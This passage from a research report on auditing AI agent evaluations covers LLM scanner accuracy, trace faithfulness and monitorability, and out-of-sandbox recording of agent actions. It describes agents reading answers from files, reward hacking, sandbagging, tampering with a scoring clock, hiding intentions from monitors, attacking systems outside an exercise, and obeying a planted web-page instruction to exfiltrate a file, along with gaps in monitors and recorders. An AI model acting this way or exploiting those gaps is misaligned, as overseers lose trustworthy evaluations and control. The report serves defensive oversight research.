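| Ambiguous format | GPT-5.4 | 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.30 | 20 |
| Ambiguous format | Sonnet 4.6 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.37 | 20 |
| Tool failure | GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.27 | 10 |
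| Tool failure | Sonnet 4.6 | 0.17 | 0.92 | 0.14 | 10 |

The two models had the same F1 for detecting access to ground truth, but GPT-5.4 found more of the violations and raised more false alarms. When a run counted as flagged if either model flagged it, sensitivity rose to 0.75 and specificity fell to 0.80. The estimates are rough, especially where people confirmed few violations. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.4's sensitivity to tool failure runs from 0.42 to 1.00.

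One CORE-Bench run shows a scanner working well. The task was to run three scripts in order and report the labels of the orange and blue lines in the plot that the last script draws. The agent, GPT-5.4, wrote that it might be able to get the labels from the last step alone. It opened the plotting script, found both labels in the source code, and never ran any of the scripts. The scanner, Sonnet 4.6, gave the run a 3 and cited the messages in which the agent opened the file. The human grader agreed.

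On CVE-Bench, the scanners wrongly flagged almost every run for access to ground truth, because they treated finding protected information as a leak when it is part of the task. Some runs were hard even for people to judge. In one, the agent attacked a web application using a secret key that apparently came from its training data, since the key appeared in neither the prompt nor any tool output. Both scanners and the human grader gave this run a 1, because it could count as contamination or as fair use of public knowledge.

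Most of the other systematic errors also came from misunderstanding what the benchmark's developers intended. CORE-Bench deliberately leaves out software packages so that the agent must install them. GPT-5.4 often reported the missing packages as a tool failure, while Sonnet 4.6 treated them as part of the task. In one τ²-Bench run, the customer asked which order contained a tablet and the customer-service side replied with the order number. GPT-5.4 gave the run a 3 for leaking the answer, while Sonnet 4.6 and the human grader gave it a 0. The prompts had never been tried on conversations with a customer.

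Mohl and colleagues regard these figures as a reasonable lower bound on what scanners can do, because they chose mid-priced models, adjusted the prompts only by hand, and used the same prompts on very different benchmarks. A team auditing a single benchmark could explain that benchmark's design in the rubric, which would probably prevent mistakes like the one on CORE-Bench.

### How many flags are right

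How far an evaluator should trust a flag depends on how common violations are, as well as on the scanner's sensitivity and specificity. Suppose 5% of 1,000 runs involve improper access to the answer, and the scanner performs as GPT-5.4 did, with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.84. Of the 50 runs with a violation, it flags 0.70 × 50 = 35. Of the 950 without one, it wrongly flags 0.16 × 950 = 152. Only 35 of the 187 flags, or about 19%, are correct.

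With Sonnet 4.6's figures, the scanner would flag 21 of the violations and about 48 clean runs, so around 31% of its flags would be right. People would have far fewer transcripts to check, but the scanner would miss 29 violations instead of 15.

Precision was higher in the study itself, where, after reweighting, 39% of GPT-5.4's flags for access to ground truth were correct. The published figures imply that about one in seven test transcripts had this flaw. A scanner's precision on a benchmark where the flaw is common is therefore a poor guide to its precision on one where the flaw is rarer, even if the scanner works equally well on both.

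Nobody should report a raw flag rate as a cheating rate. In this example, the scanner flags 18.7% of runs when the true rate is 5%. The flags are still useful for deciding which runs to read. A person who checks all 187 flagged runs finds 35 violations, whereas 187 runs chosen at random would contain about nine.

### How many clean runs are enough

An audit may also find nothing, and the evaluator then needs to know what rate of violations this rules out. Let p be the true rate, s the sensitivity of whoever or whatever is reading, and n the number of runs. The chance of detecting a violation in any one run is ps. If the runs are independent, the chance of detecting none in n runs is (1 − ps)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence, this has to be at most 0.05 when p is 0.05, which gives

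n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.05s).

A reader who caught every violation would need 59 runs. The number rises to 74 at a sensitivity of 0.8, which Mohl and colleagues assume for people, and to 119 at 0.5, their cautious assumption for scanners. At 0.17, Sonnet 4.6's sensitivity to tool failure, it would be 351. The calculation also assumes that a person checks every flag and dismisses the false ones, so "none" means no confirmed violations.

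Independence is the weaker assumption, because many flaws belong to a task and every attempt at that task is exposed to them. Seventy-four runs, with about ten attempts at each of seven or eight tasks, would provide little evidence about the rest of the benchmark. A scanner's errors can also repeat. If it fails to recognise one kind of leak, checking more runs with the same leak won't help. Sampling many different tasks brings the runs closer to independence. Even then, the result applies only to the model tested, since another might find a route that this one never tried.

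The formula also requires a value for s, which takes a lot of work to estimate. Mohl and colleagues set a target of about 100 confirmed violations. If 10% of transcripts contained a violation, people would have to screen about 1,000 transcripts to find that many. They did not reach that target for any of the four flaws. The number of clean runs needed ranges from 59 to 142 across the confidence interval for GPT-5.4's sensitivity to tool failure.

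### Human labels miss things too

All of these measurements treat the human grade as correct, although people also overlook violations in long transcripts full of code. They understate a scanner's accuracy when it catches a violation that the person missed, because the catch is counted as a false alarm, and overstate it when both miss the violation. Mohl and colleagues acknowledge that their human graders may have missed some violations, and say that some of the problems their scanners found would have been difficult or impossible for their reviewers to identify unaided.

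People also disagree about what counts as a problem. In the τ-Bench Airline audit, the two human teams gave the same verdict on 41 of 50 tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched Kirgis and colleagues' team on 40. However, that team had seen which tasks the models flagged before checking the tasks by hand, which may have brought its verdicts closer to the models'.

Mohl and colleagues' test has a similar weakness, because the graders could see the scanners' output, which Dubois and colleagues recommend hiding. On the development transcripts, where the graders worked without seeing that output, their agreement with the scanners on ambiguous format was poor. Weighted kappa was 0.19 for GPT-5.4 and 0.14 for Sonnet 4.6, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On the test transcripts, it was 0.74 and 0.49. Scanners usually do worse on new material than on the material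 used to tune them, so the rise suggests that the output influenced the graders. However, differences between the benchmarks may also explain the rise, and agreement on access to ground truth did not rise consistently.

### Does a judging model only move the problem?

Kirgis and colleagues discuss an objection to the whole method. If a benchmark score needs an audit before anyone can trust it, the auditing model needs one too, and so on without end. That model has to apply a complicated rubric to a long transcript, so its verdicts may be as unreliable as the score. Auditing also costs money that could pay for more runs or tasks.

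They reply that looking for one behaviour in a finished transcript takes less skill than working coherently through thousands of steps, so a model that is a poor agent can still be a competent grader. Grading also takes less compute, because the judging model processes the transcript only a few times, whereas the agent had to process its growing context at every step. They claim only that log analysis gives a valuable signal at reasonable cost.

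The evidence supports this reply for some problems. The refusal scanner was almost perfect, but Sonnet 4.6 reached an F1 of just 0.14 on tool failures, a task that also required only reading. Deciding whether a missing package is a fault or part of the exercise requires knowing how the benchmark was designed, and the transcript may not include that information.

A stronger answer to the regress is to end it with human checking. If a person confirms every flag, the reported violations rest on that person's judgement, and the scanner only chooses which transcripts to read. The evaluator still depends on the scanner for the unflagged runs, but can estimate how many violations it missed by having people read a random sample of them. This takes limited work, but the result leaves out any violations the readers miss.

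Adding a second scanner is a weaker safeguard. Dubois and colleagues warn that models acting as judges sometimes favour their own output or that of similar models, and in Mohl and colleagues' study both scanner models had also produced many of the transcripts. Running the same scanner twice tests only its consistency. When GPT-5.4 checked the development transcripts for access to ground truth, its repeated runs agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.74 but with people at only 0.50. Using two different models helps more. When both models agreed on a transcript, their verdict was more likely to match the human one.

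Better scanners would not catch violations that leave no trace in the transcript. While developing their scanners, Mohl and colleagues gave some agents the reference solution in a system message, told them not to reveal it, and removed that message from the transcripts the scanners read. The rest of the transcript rarely showed clearly that the agent had the solution. Many of these agents worked through the task as usual, and some submitted their own solution and failed. The scanners almost always flagged runs in which the agent was told to reveal its access, for example by announcing that it knew the answer, but Mohl and colleagues consider such runs much less realistic.

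## How far can an agent's written reasoning be trusted as evidence?

An evaluator who cites a reasoning trace may be making any of three claims: that the trace records a step, such as the agent considering whether to read the answer from a file; that this step influenced what the agent did next; or that the trace leaves out nothing important.

In the CORE-Bench run described in the previous section, GPT-5.4 wrote about a possible shortcut and then opened the plotting script. The text shows that the agent recorded the idea, and the action that followed makes it likely that the idea mattered, although the agent might have opened the script anyway. But a trace alone cannot show that nothing was left out. For example, most of the agents that Mohl and colleagues gave the solution in advance left no clear sign of it in their traces.

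Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer, and a behaviour monitorable if someone reading the trace or the output can detect it more accurately than a baseline guess. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that evidence for one doesn't establish the other. For example, an agent might write that it copied a fix but give a false reason for doing so, and the admission may be all an auditor needs. An agent might also set out its real reasoning without the auditor being able to tell whether that reasoning is right.

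### Admissions and silence

In April 2025, Anthropic researchers measured how often models leave something that influenced them out of their written reasoning. As Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports, they added hints about the answer to test questions and looked at the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its trace in 25% of those cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

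At rates like these, a stated intention to cheat is strong evidence of cheating, but a clean trace is only weak evidence of honesty. Suppose agents used a leaked answer in 200 of 1,000 runs and, like Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the hints, mentioned it a quarter of the time. That gives 50 runs that admit using the leak and 150 that don't. If 1% of the other 800 runs contain a sentence that reads like an admission, that adds 8. Agents then used the leak in 86% of the 58 runs with an apparent admission and 16% of the 942 runs without one, which is not much lower than the overall rate of 20%. The 20% and 1% are illustrative, and a hint in an exam question differs from a leaked patch, but a clean trace is weak evidence whenever agents often omit the shortcuts they take.

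An evaluator can also use an admission to decide what to look for in the record of actions, and should check that record because agents don't always do what they write. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 considered deliberately underperforming on a test of its abilities and then answered honestly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, describes a set of impossible coding tasks on which the older GPT-5.6 Sol caused false alarms because its traces contained hacks that it had tried and later removed. A written plan to cheat is good evidence that the agent had the idea, but it doesn't invalidate a pass unless the agent carried out the plan.

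Researchers disagree about whether a trace is unfaithful if it doesn't mention a hint the model used. According to Exame, Zaman and Srivastava showed in 2026 that a hint can shape the steps a model writes down even if the model never mentions it. For some models, other measures of faithfulness accepted more than half of the explanations that had been rejected for not mentioning the hint. Judging traces by whether they mention the hint may therefore exaggerate how often they misrepresent a model's reasoning. But an unmentioned leak is still a problem for an auditor who wants to know whether an agent used it, even if the trace counts as faithful.

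A model's written reasoning can also be false. In another experiment, the Anthropic researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints. The models often invented justifications for those answers without mentioning the hints. This is worse than only leaving out the hints, because a false justification gives the reader a reason to accept the answer.

### Did the written step matter?

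Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways in which a readable trace can fail to reflect the underlying computation, each with its own test:

- The model settles on an answer early and writes a justification for it afterwards. Researchers test for this by adding a cue, such as a hint, and checking whether the trace acknowledges it.
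- The model needs the extra computation that comes with writing more text, but the words don't describe that computation. Researchers alter the trace and check whether performance falls as expected.
- The model encodes reasoning in its choice or order of words, which is called steganography. Researchers reword the trace while keeping its apparent meaning, and a drop in performance suggests that the exact wording mattered.

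These tests measure how far evaluators can trust a model's traces in general. An auditor looking at a finished run usually has only the text and can't use the tests to find out whether a particular sentence influenced a particular action.

Even when a written step influences the answer, a reader may misjudge it. Li and colleagues studied this with code-analysis tasks similar to those in BrokenBench. They found a pattern in DeepSeek-14B's internal activity associated with the model writing that it had found a vulnerability. Suppressing this pattern changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while suppressing random patterns changed it in 5 to 11. The difference is only borderline significant (p = 0.051), but is some evidence that the stated step influenced the verdict.

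Li and colleagues then gave a jury of three OpenAI models the code, the trace, the final answer and the reference answer, and asked it to label each analysis correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury matched the human label 42% of the time, whereas always choosing "correct" would have scored 53%. It judged analyses from three models and labelled only 4 of the 34 incorrect ones as incorrect. In one case, DeepSeek-14B claimed that null characters hidden inside a string would cause a buffer overflow. The jury unanimously accepted this, although the string functions all stop at the same null character, so the buffer was large enough.

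### MALT and the value of the trace

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, released a dataset called MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts) in October 2025. METR had been using language models to check its evaluations for suspicious behaviour but had no reliable labels for testing these monitors. MALT contains 10,919 transcripts from 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks.

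METR found 103 natural examples of reward hacking in the transcripts through odd scores, keyword searches and automated classification, then reviewed them by hand. Natural examples of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) were much harder to find, and METR has none for most types. It therefore instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform in various ways without revealing this in its code or output. Another model then edited the traces to remove any mention of those instructions. MALT has 1,505 such prompted runs.

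People also confirmed 1,014 runs as benign. The other 8,229 are only presumed benign, and METR estimates that 6% of these labels are wrong. That would be about 490 runs, nearly five times the number of natural reward-hacking examples. METR tested its monitors only on runs that people had reviewed, so this error does not affect the results below, but it would affect the results of anyone who treated every label as correct.

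Each monitor read a transcript and gave it a suspicion score from 0 to 10. An evaluator then has to choose a threshold above which runs are flagged. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the share of bad runs caught against the share of benign runs wrongly flagged. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen bad run scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

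| Behaviour | Best AUROC | Caught at a 5% false-positive rate | Effect of hiding the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 0.96 | 87% | Little difference |
| Sandbagging | 0.91 | 78% | Clearly worse |

METR chose the 5% rate because it would produce roughly as many false alarms as its staff could check during an evaluation. In its summary, METR puts the share caught at 80–90%.

The last column shows when a trace is most useful. Reward hacking has to appear in the agent's actions, for example in its code, so a monitor can often detect it without the reasoning. An agent that sandbags by deliberately making a mistake may produce the same code as one that makes the mistake by accident, and the trace might be the only way to tell them apart. The result for reward hacking is less certain, because few of those runs had visible traces. The sandbagging figures come mainly from staged and often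 obvious examples, and METR warns that real sandbagging could be impossible to detect from a single transcript, even with the reasoning.

The monitors performed about as well when METR made the traces harder to understand, for instance by rewriting them to be vaguer or to mix several languages. Yet monitors sometimes missed obvious cases. When one agent tampered with the clock used for scoring to make its code appear faster, the monitor o4-mini gave the run a 0, with a statement that the agent had not interfered with any timers.

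Seeing an agent's written reasoning can even make a monitor miss more violations. Exame describes a simulated security test by UK AISI in which GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, checked runs in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the record of actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's system card for the newer model does not give the number of runs or explain the result. The reasoning may have given the monitor plausible excuses for the violations, and UK AISI warns that related models may share blind spots. An evaluator can guard against this by scanning each transcript twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and having a person read the runs on which the verdicts differ.

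### Tasks that need long reasoning

Traces should be most informative when a task requires a lot of reasoning. A model can do only a limited amount of computation in one pass through its network, so on longer problems today's models usually write down intermediate steps and build on them, which makes the text part of the computation. When a model can answer in one pass, it doesn't need to write out steps, and anything it writes may be a justification for an answer it had already reached. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommended investing in trace monitoring but warned that the ability to monitor traces might be easily lost.

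Several experiments fit this argument. In OpenAI's monitorability tests, longer reasoning traces were easier to monitor, and monitoring only actions and outputs worked far worse than monitoring the trace. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that in MonitorBench, a planted cue was harder to detect when it mainly affected the final response than when another condition also shaped the intermediate reasoning.

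However, models have to write down less of their reasoning than they used to. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reports that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its trace. In some of the tests described in the system card, OpenAI adds something to the task, such as a hint, and a monitor has to say whether the addition influenced the answer. In others, the monitor has to identify which steps the model took or predict a property of the result, such as whether the model cheated. The score is the product of the monitor's sensitivity and specificity.

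When monitors saw only the trace, Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most trace lengths, though the gap narrowed as traces grew longer. OpenAI attributes most of the decline to Astra writing shorter traces, some of them empty, that leave out the evidence a monitor needs. Wording also contributed, because on the impossible coding tasks Astra often described its workaround as ordinary restructuring of the code, while GPT-5.6 Sol more openly wrote that it was bypassing a constraint. A rubric based on explicit admissions would miss descriptions like Astra's.

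Even a longer trace may omit something that influenced the answer. When OpenAI tested Astra by adding a patient's opinion to a health question, the opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in even its longer traces appeared independent of that opinion. Astra acknowledged the opinion in its final answers more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Auditors should therefore compare the trace with the final answer, since either may contain information missing from the other.

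Astra can also do much more without writing any reasoning. Tests by UK AISI suggest that the tasks it can handle this way may have become about ten times longer, measured in human working time. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning for a difficult task inside unrelated text, and concludes that the risk of undetected misbehaviour may be largely limited to tasks that need little written reasoning. This is less reassuring for benchmarks, because many shortcuts are easy. An agent may need little reasoning to open a later version of the code, far less than it would need to fix the bug itself.

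Models have also become better at controlling what they write in their reasoning traces. OpenAI gave models ordinary questions with an instruction about the trace, such as avoiding certain words. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. For one history question, OpenAI told the models to think about anything except the question. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug near a window, then answered correctly. This shows that a trace can have nothing to do with the answer that follows it, but not that Astra would disguise its reasoning unprompted, because it was following an instruction.

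Earlier in 2026, OpenAI described its models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor. Other developers report smaller changes since then. Davies and Bearman quote Google DeepMind as calling the monitorability of Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging compared to past models", although the model's traces remain readable and it controls them no better than Gemini 3.1 Pro does. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 has slightly more control over its traces than an earlier version. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's next system card, quotes the company's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading trace monitoring in some tests. In December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening.

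### Training can change what the trace reveals

Davies and Bearman, citing experiments by Baker and colleagues, warn that penalising incriminating sentences in a model's traces during training encourages the model to hide its intention without changing its behaviour. They also cite work by Skaf and colleagues in which models learned to encode their reasoning after training that supervised the reasoning steps. An auditor would then see fewer admissions from a model that cheats as often as before, so a drop in admissions between two versions of a model is poor evidence of improvement unless the record of actions shows a similar drop in cheating.

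Avoiding such penalties may not be enough to keep written reasoning trustworthy. OpenAI is fairly confident that Astra's training included no significant direct grading of its traces, yet the model's control over them increased during reinforcement learning, the stage in which it learns from rewards. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can both increase this control. It also found that better base models and some architectural changes improved models' ability to reason without a written trace. OpenAI calls the two abilities, controlling traces and reasoning without them, imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

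Architecture became a public issue when Astra was released. Fortune (2026) reported that the model uses a looped design, which passes information through parts of the network repeatedly and so allows more reasoning without text. Several safety experts told Fortune they worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the design, and OpenAI attributes none of the increase in trace control to architectural changes.

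### What evaluators actually receive

Many evaluators never see a model's raw reasoning trace. Li and colleagues distinguish this trace from a processed version, such as a provider's summary, and from an explanation written for the user. A summary may leave out hesitation, backtracking and self-correction, and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. Li and colleagues did not measure these losses.

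Providers differ in how much of their models' reasoning they reveal. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI gives customers summaries of its models' reasoning and withholds the raw text. Google displays the full reasoning in one of its consoles, but programs that call the model receive only a cryptographic signature, which contains no readable reasoning. Anthropic has a setting that returns the raw trace. In MALT, only 4,426 of the 10,919 transcripts include reasoning. METR used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for its staged sandbagging partly because Anthropic exposed that model's raw traces.

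Developers have reasons to withhold traces. Competitors could train their own models on them, and the traces sometimes contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Davies and Bearman therefore recommend giving access only to qualified outsiders, such as accredited researchers and government bodies. METR has received raw traces from several developers under such an arrangement.

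Even privileged access can be limited. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, had three days to test Astra and could see its reasoning on two of them. Apollo had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5. For a time, OpenAI asked UK AISI to process Astra's raw reasoning only with OpenAI's own models, which UK AISI says made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. The restriction also prevented UK AISI from giving the full traces to a monitor not built on an OpenAI model, the obvious way to test whether shared blind spots explained the 51% miss rate.

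Raw traces are not always readable. In one report on misbehaving agents, OpenAI printed plain-language interpretations alongside the original reasoning. Davies and Bearman propose that developers publish a legibility score from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow). A language model, calibrated against human ratings, would rate the traces.

An audit should therefore state which form of reasoning its reader saw, and the evaluator should validate the scanner on that form. A scanner that performs well on raw traces may do much worse on summaries. If a summary contains no admission, the model may not have written one, or the summariser may have left it out.

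### Agents that suspect a test

A trace can also show that the agent suspects someone is testing it. Exame reports that OpenAI looked for such suspicions in six models in November 2026. Depending on the model, they appeared in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test and in 4.6% to 23.5% of sampled sessions of real work in Codex.

An agent's suspicion that it is being tested doesn't by itself invalidate its score. If the suspicion makes the agent try its best, the score is still a fair measure of its ability. The suspicion matters when it changes how the agent works. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, identified BrowseComp and decrypted the answers. An agent might also underperform because it expects a high score to have unwelcome consequences. Suspicion matters most for claims about behaviour. If an agent avoids a shortcut only because it thinks an evaluator is watching, its restraint is weak evidence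 of what it would do elsewhere.

Apollo Research found written awareness of being tested in 41.1% of Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about whether the model acts as its developers intend.

Awareness of being tested can also make bad behaviour harder to interpret. UK AISI placed Astra in simulated hacking exercises with internet access that appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra sometimes attacked software projects outside the exercise, and its traces often considered whether the environment was simulated. If it attacked only when it correctly believed that nothing was real, the attacks would be weaker evidence of how it would treat real systems. But in earlier incidents, other companies' models wrote that parts of a real environment were simulated and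 then acted out of scope. An agent's statement that it is in a simulation is therefore not good evidence that it would behave well outside one.

An evaluator can check whether a model's awareness of being evaluated affects a result by excluding the runs in which the model mentions it. OpenAI did this when it compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on about 54,000 simulated coding tasks. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour, and about 57% fewer after OpenAI removed the tasks on which either model had written about being evaluated. Written awareness therefore doesn't seem to explain why Astra received fewer flags. But this check can't remove runs in which a model suspected a test but didn't say so in writing, and Astra writes less of its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol does.

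## How can code, tool use and file access be recorded from outside the sandbox?

An agent that writes down little of its reasoning still has to start programs, open files and send network requests. An evaluator can record these actions without relying on anything the agent writes, as Abdelnabi and colleagues proposed. Researchers who build monitoring tools for agents have tested several ways to do this, mostly for security or debugging.

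### Six places to put a recorder

The closest point to the agent for recording file access is inside the process that runs its code. A process is a running program with its own memory. The evaluator replaces the programming language's usual file functions with versions that write a log entry before opening a file. Each entry can include the name of the script as well as the file, and the same code can block access. Atinafu and Cohen (2026) use this method in *RewardHackingAgents* but note that it can miss files opened by a subprocess, which is a separate program that the script starts. Code in the same process may also be able to turn off the logging.

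The harness has to pass on every tool call anyway, so logging each command, its arguments and its output should add little overhead. If the log stays outside the sandbox, the agent can't edit it. But the log covers only what the agent requested and what came back. Wong and Chen (2026) point out in *ExecWeave* that a logged shell command doesn't prove that the corresponding program ran. The log also leaves out what a program did after it started.

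Some scaffolds write their own session logs, which may be on the same disk as the agent's work. A checksum can reveal changes to a log, but Wong and Chen warn that the checksums in their own system offer no protection if the agent can rewrite both the log and the checksum. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang and colleagues found little reporting of tamper-evident logs in the 71 works they reviewed.

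Evaluators can also copy the sandbox's files before and after a run and compare the copies. The comparison reveals an edited test or a new file, but not a file that the agent only read or one that it changed and then restored. If the harness makes the copies from outside after the agent has stopped, the agent can't alter them. The time and storage needed depend on how much data there is to copy.

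Taking snapshots more often catches more short-lived processes but still misses some. Wong and Chen tested a recorder that lists the running processes at fixed intervals. It caught a process lasting about 16 milliseconds in 18 of 30 trials when it checked every 20 milliseconds, and in none of 30 when it checked every half-second. The recorder also made the test workloads take between 62% and 409% longer. Those workloads did little except file and process operations, so the relative slowdown would probably be smaller for an agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model to respond.

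A more complete record comes from the kernel, the core of the operating system. Programs have to go through the kernel to use the disk or the network. They do this with system calls, and there are separate calls for opening a file, starting a program and making a network connection. A recorder in the kernel can therefore capture these requests whether they come from a Python script, a compiled program or a subprocess.

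Linux offers several ways to record an agent's activity from outside the sandbox. The debugging tool strace follows chosen processes and reports their system calls. The audit subsystem writes selected events to a log, but Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026) note in *Agent-Warden* that constant context switches and copying data out of the kernel slow the machine. Newer tools use eBPF (extended Berkeley Packet Filter), which lets an administrator attach a small program to chosen kernel events. The kernel checks that the program will finish and use memory safely before loading it. The program can then filter events inside the kernel and pass on only those from the agent and the processes it started.

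Three eBPF recorders for agents have published overhead figures. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) records system calls and the decrypted messages between the agent and its model. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also tracks how files the agent wrote affect programs that run later. Agent-Warden covers processes and ordinary files.

| Recorder | Test | Added running time |
|---|---|---|
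| AgentSight, measured by Zheng and colleagues | Three Claude Code tasks, 3 runs each | 0.4–4.9% |
| AgentSight, measured by Bao and colleagues | Three Claude Code tasks, 5 runs each | 1.7–4.5% |
| AgentLoupe | The same tasks as in the row above | 4.5–8.0% |
| Agent-Warden | 1,000 cycles of process and file operations, 90 rounds | 0.2–3.5% |

Based on these figures, system-call tracing seems to add less than a tenth to the running time, which most evaluators could accept. The figures are too imprecise to rank the tools. One task appeared to run 0.1% faster with AgentLoupe, with its file tracking turned off, than with no recorder, so differences of that size are noise. Most of the measurements come from each tool's own developers, though the two sets of results for AgentSight broadly agree.

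Kernel recorders have gaps too. Agent-Warden misses network activity, files that a program maps directly into its memory, and a newer Linux interface that handles file operations in batches. A record that a program opened a file doesn't show which parts it read. Cui and colleagues assume that the agent has not gained control of the kernel, because an agent with that control could disable the recorder.

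The type of sandbox determines whether the evaluator can trace the agent's programs from outside. A container shares the host machine's kernel, so the evaluator can run the recorder on the host, where the agent can't reach it unless it breaks out. A virtual machine has its own kernel and looks like a single process from the host. To trace individual programs in it, the evaluator would have to put the recorder inside. *Tracekit Box* (2026), which describes a system for running agents in small virtual machines, rejects this design because code with administrator rights could kill the recorder or feed it false information.

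An evaluator can observe the virtual machine through the hypervisor, the software that runs it and allocates its hardware. This technique, called virtual machine introspection, dates from 2003. According to *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026), the hypervisor can observe the machine's entire state, while programs inside can't modify the observing code and have difficulty detecting it. The difficulty of detection is useful with agents that change their behaviour when they suspect a test. The evaluator can either copy the machine's memory at intervals, which misses whatever happens between copies, or collect information whenever a particular event occurs.

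The hypervisor provides only memory contents and processor values. Software has to reconstruct the list of processes and open files from these, using knowledge of how the guest's operating system arranges its data, so interpretation takes most of the effort. Virtual machine introspection also fails on confidential virtual machines, whose hardware prevents the hypervisor from reading their memory, as *RealmEye* (2026) explains.

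The furthest place to record from is the network connection. A proxy relays requests between the sandbox and the internet and can log each one. In *Tracekit Box*, the virtual machine has no network card, so everything that leaves has to pass through a channel on the host, which makes its own record. The agent can't bypass or edit that record, but the record covers only what crosses the sandbox boundary. If a script reads an answer file already in the sandbox, the proxy logs nothing. Most web traffic is encrypted, so the proxy logs the site and the time but not the page, unless the evaluator sets up the sandbox to let the proxy decrypt it.

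### One script, six records

Suppose an agent has to train a classifier and runs `python prepare.py` through its shell tool. The script opens `test_labels.csv`, which contains the correct answers for the test data. It then starts a separate program to download a web page, and prints "done".

| Recorder | What it records |
|---|---|
| Log inside the script's process | `prepare.py` opened `test_labels.csv` |
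| Harness's tool-call log | The command `python prepare.py` and the output "done" |
| File snapshots | The script itself and any files it saved |
| System-call trace | Python started, opened `test_labels.csv` and started another program, which connected to a network address |
| Observation from beneath the virtual machine | Memory from which the evaluator can work out which programs were running and which files they had open |
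| Network proxy | A request to the website and, if the proxy can decrypt it, the page |

The tool-call log is easy to read, but it doesn't include the file access or the download. If the agent wrote the script through an earlier tool call, the log also includes the code, and a reader might notice the file name there. Reading the logged code won't help if the agent downloaded the script or if the script computes the file name while it runs.

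The system-call trace records both actions but doesn't show what the agent was trying to do. The script may have been collecting test answers or checking the format of every data file in the folder. Zheng and colleagues call this the semantic gap, the distance between an agent's high-level intention and its low-level actions. The number of recorded events makes the problem worse, because starting Python alone opens many library files. *BenchShield* (2026) reduces this number by recording only events that can affect the score.

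### Joining tool calls to system events

An evaluator can infer which system events belong to which tool call. AgentSight uses three clues: whether the agent started the process, directly or through another program; whether the event came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model response; and whether a file name, web address or command from the response reappears in the system call. A second language model then reads the combined record and looks for actions that don't fit the task.

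Zheng and colleagues tested this on an agent that was asked to build a program. The agent followed a hidden instruction on a web page to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight combined 521 events into 37, and the second model flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its stated goal. The test shows that joining the records can work, but one planted attack is too few to estimate an error rate.

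These clues fail when an action has a delayed effect. Bao and colleagues describe an agent that schedules a program to run an hour later. By then the agent's process has ended and the system's scheduler starts the program, so neither its parent process nor its timing connects it to the agent. AgentLoupe handles this by labeling every file the agent writes and passing the label to any program that later reads the file. In the test, it traced the scheduled program back to the exchange with the model that had led to it. No one has measured how often its labels are wrong.

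Delayed effects matter for benchmarks because the agent usually finishes before grading begins. Abdelnabi and colleagues cite an audit that found agents could change test results through configuration files. The change takes effect when the grader loads the file, in a process that the agent did not start. An evaluator who stops recording when the agent finishes, or records only the agent's own processes, would not see the change take effect.

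Cui and colleagues compared an application-level log with a kernel record of the same run, in which a script started by the agent wrote a temporary file and renamed it, and an unrelated program later read it. Langfuse, a platform that logs what an agent application reports about itself, recorded the prompts and model calls but none of the file operations. Agent-Warden, which produced the kernel record, missed the prompts but captured the whole chain of file operations in all 30 repetitions of each test set-up. The researchers had planned the chain in advance, so this result shows that Agent-Warden is reliable on a known pattern, but not how accurate it is on ordinary agent behaviour.

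Joining records can also lead to false accusations. ExecWeave links a command to a process only if exactly one process within a short period, three seconds by default, looks compatible. But when Wong and Chen removed the true process from the record and left one similar process, ExecWeave could link the command to that process instead. On a benchmark, such an error might lead an auditor to blame the agent for opening an answer file that the harness had opened for grading.

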